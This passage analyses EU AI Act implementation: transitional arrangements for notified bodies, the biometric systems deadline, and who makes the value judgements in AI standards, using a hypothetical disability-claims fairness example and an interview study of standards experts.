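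The EU temporarily allows notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in them too, if their existing approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This keeps assessments moving, but it lets them assess AI before any authority has fully checked their skill with it under the Act.

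Biometric systems have no such transitional arrangement, and their deadline is eight months earlier. If harmonised standards aren't ready by December 2027, developers of new biometric systems will generally need a notified body, and none may be available. Some national authorities may move faster than Team-NB expects. If they don't, the EU would have to either keep these products off the market or postpone the rules again, and its record with medical devices suggests it would postpone them.

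### Who makes the value judgements

The AI standards committee has to decide questions that are partly political. Suppose Larkfield's system handles 100 disability claims from each of two regions, and 60 are valid in the first but only 40 in the second. A perfectly accurate system would approve exactly those claims. If a standard required equal approval rates, the system could approve 50 in each region, but that would mean denying at least ten valid claims in the first and granting at least ten invalid ones in the second. Engineers can measure both kinds of fairness, accuracy and equal approval rates, but they can't determine from engineering alone which one a benefits agency should prefer.

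Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that slightly more than half the members of the European committee that makes these choices came from companies or consultancies. Civil society groups had far fewer seats, and few of them can afford the years of meetings that taking part requires. A majority of seats makes it easier for companies to remove a requirement that all of them would find expensive, though it doesn't prove that they have captured the committee.

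Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, partly because many standards bodies publish little about who proposed a standard or helped draft it. The interviewees thought international standards bodies had good reputations and sound procedures, but struggled with participation, fast-changing technology and issues that involve values. The study concentrated on bias in language models and on international bodies, though many European AI standards derive from those bodies' work.

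Defenders of the system reply that elected lawmakers have already made the basic choices. The Act sets the requirements, the Commission decides which standards to request, and a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has accepted it. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the committees fail. Parliament could not realistically debate every error rate, and a developer that dislikes a standard can still comply in another way.

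This is a good answer where the law gives clear instructions, but "accurate" and "robust" leave a lot open to interpretation. The Commission could reject a standard that was too weak, but with deadlines approaching and no alternative ready, it would be under pressure to accept what the committee produced. Developers of biometric systems also benefit less from the freedom to ignore a standard, because they must hire a notified body if they do.

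Roberts and Ziosi suggest that traditional standards bodies handle well-established problems while newer, faster organisations write the detailed technical specifications for frontier models. The EU has done something similar with its code of practice for general-purpose models. Neither arrangement settles who should choose between the two kinds of fairness in Larkfield's system. Lawmakers could make that choice themselves for each use and leave the committee to work out how to test for it.
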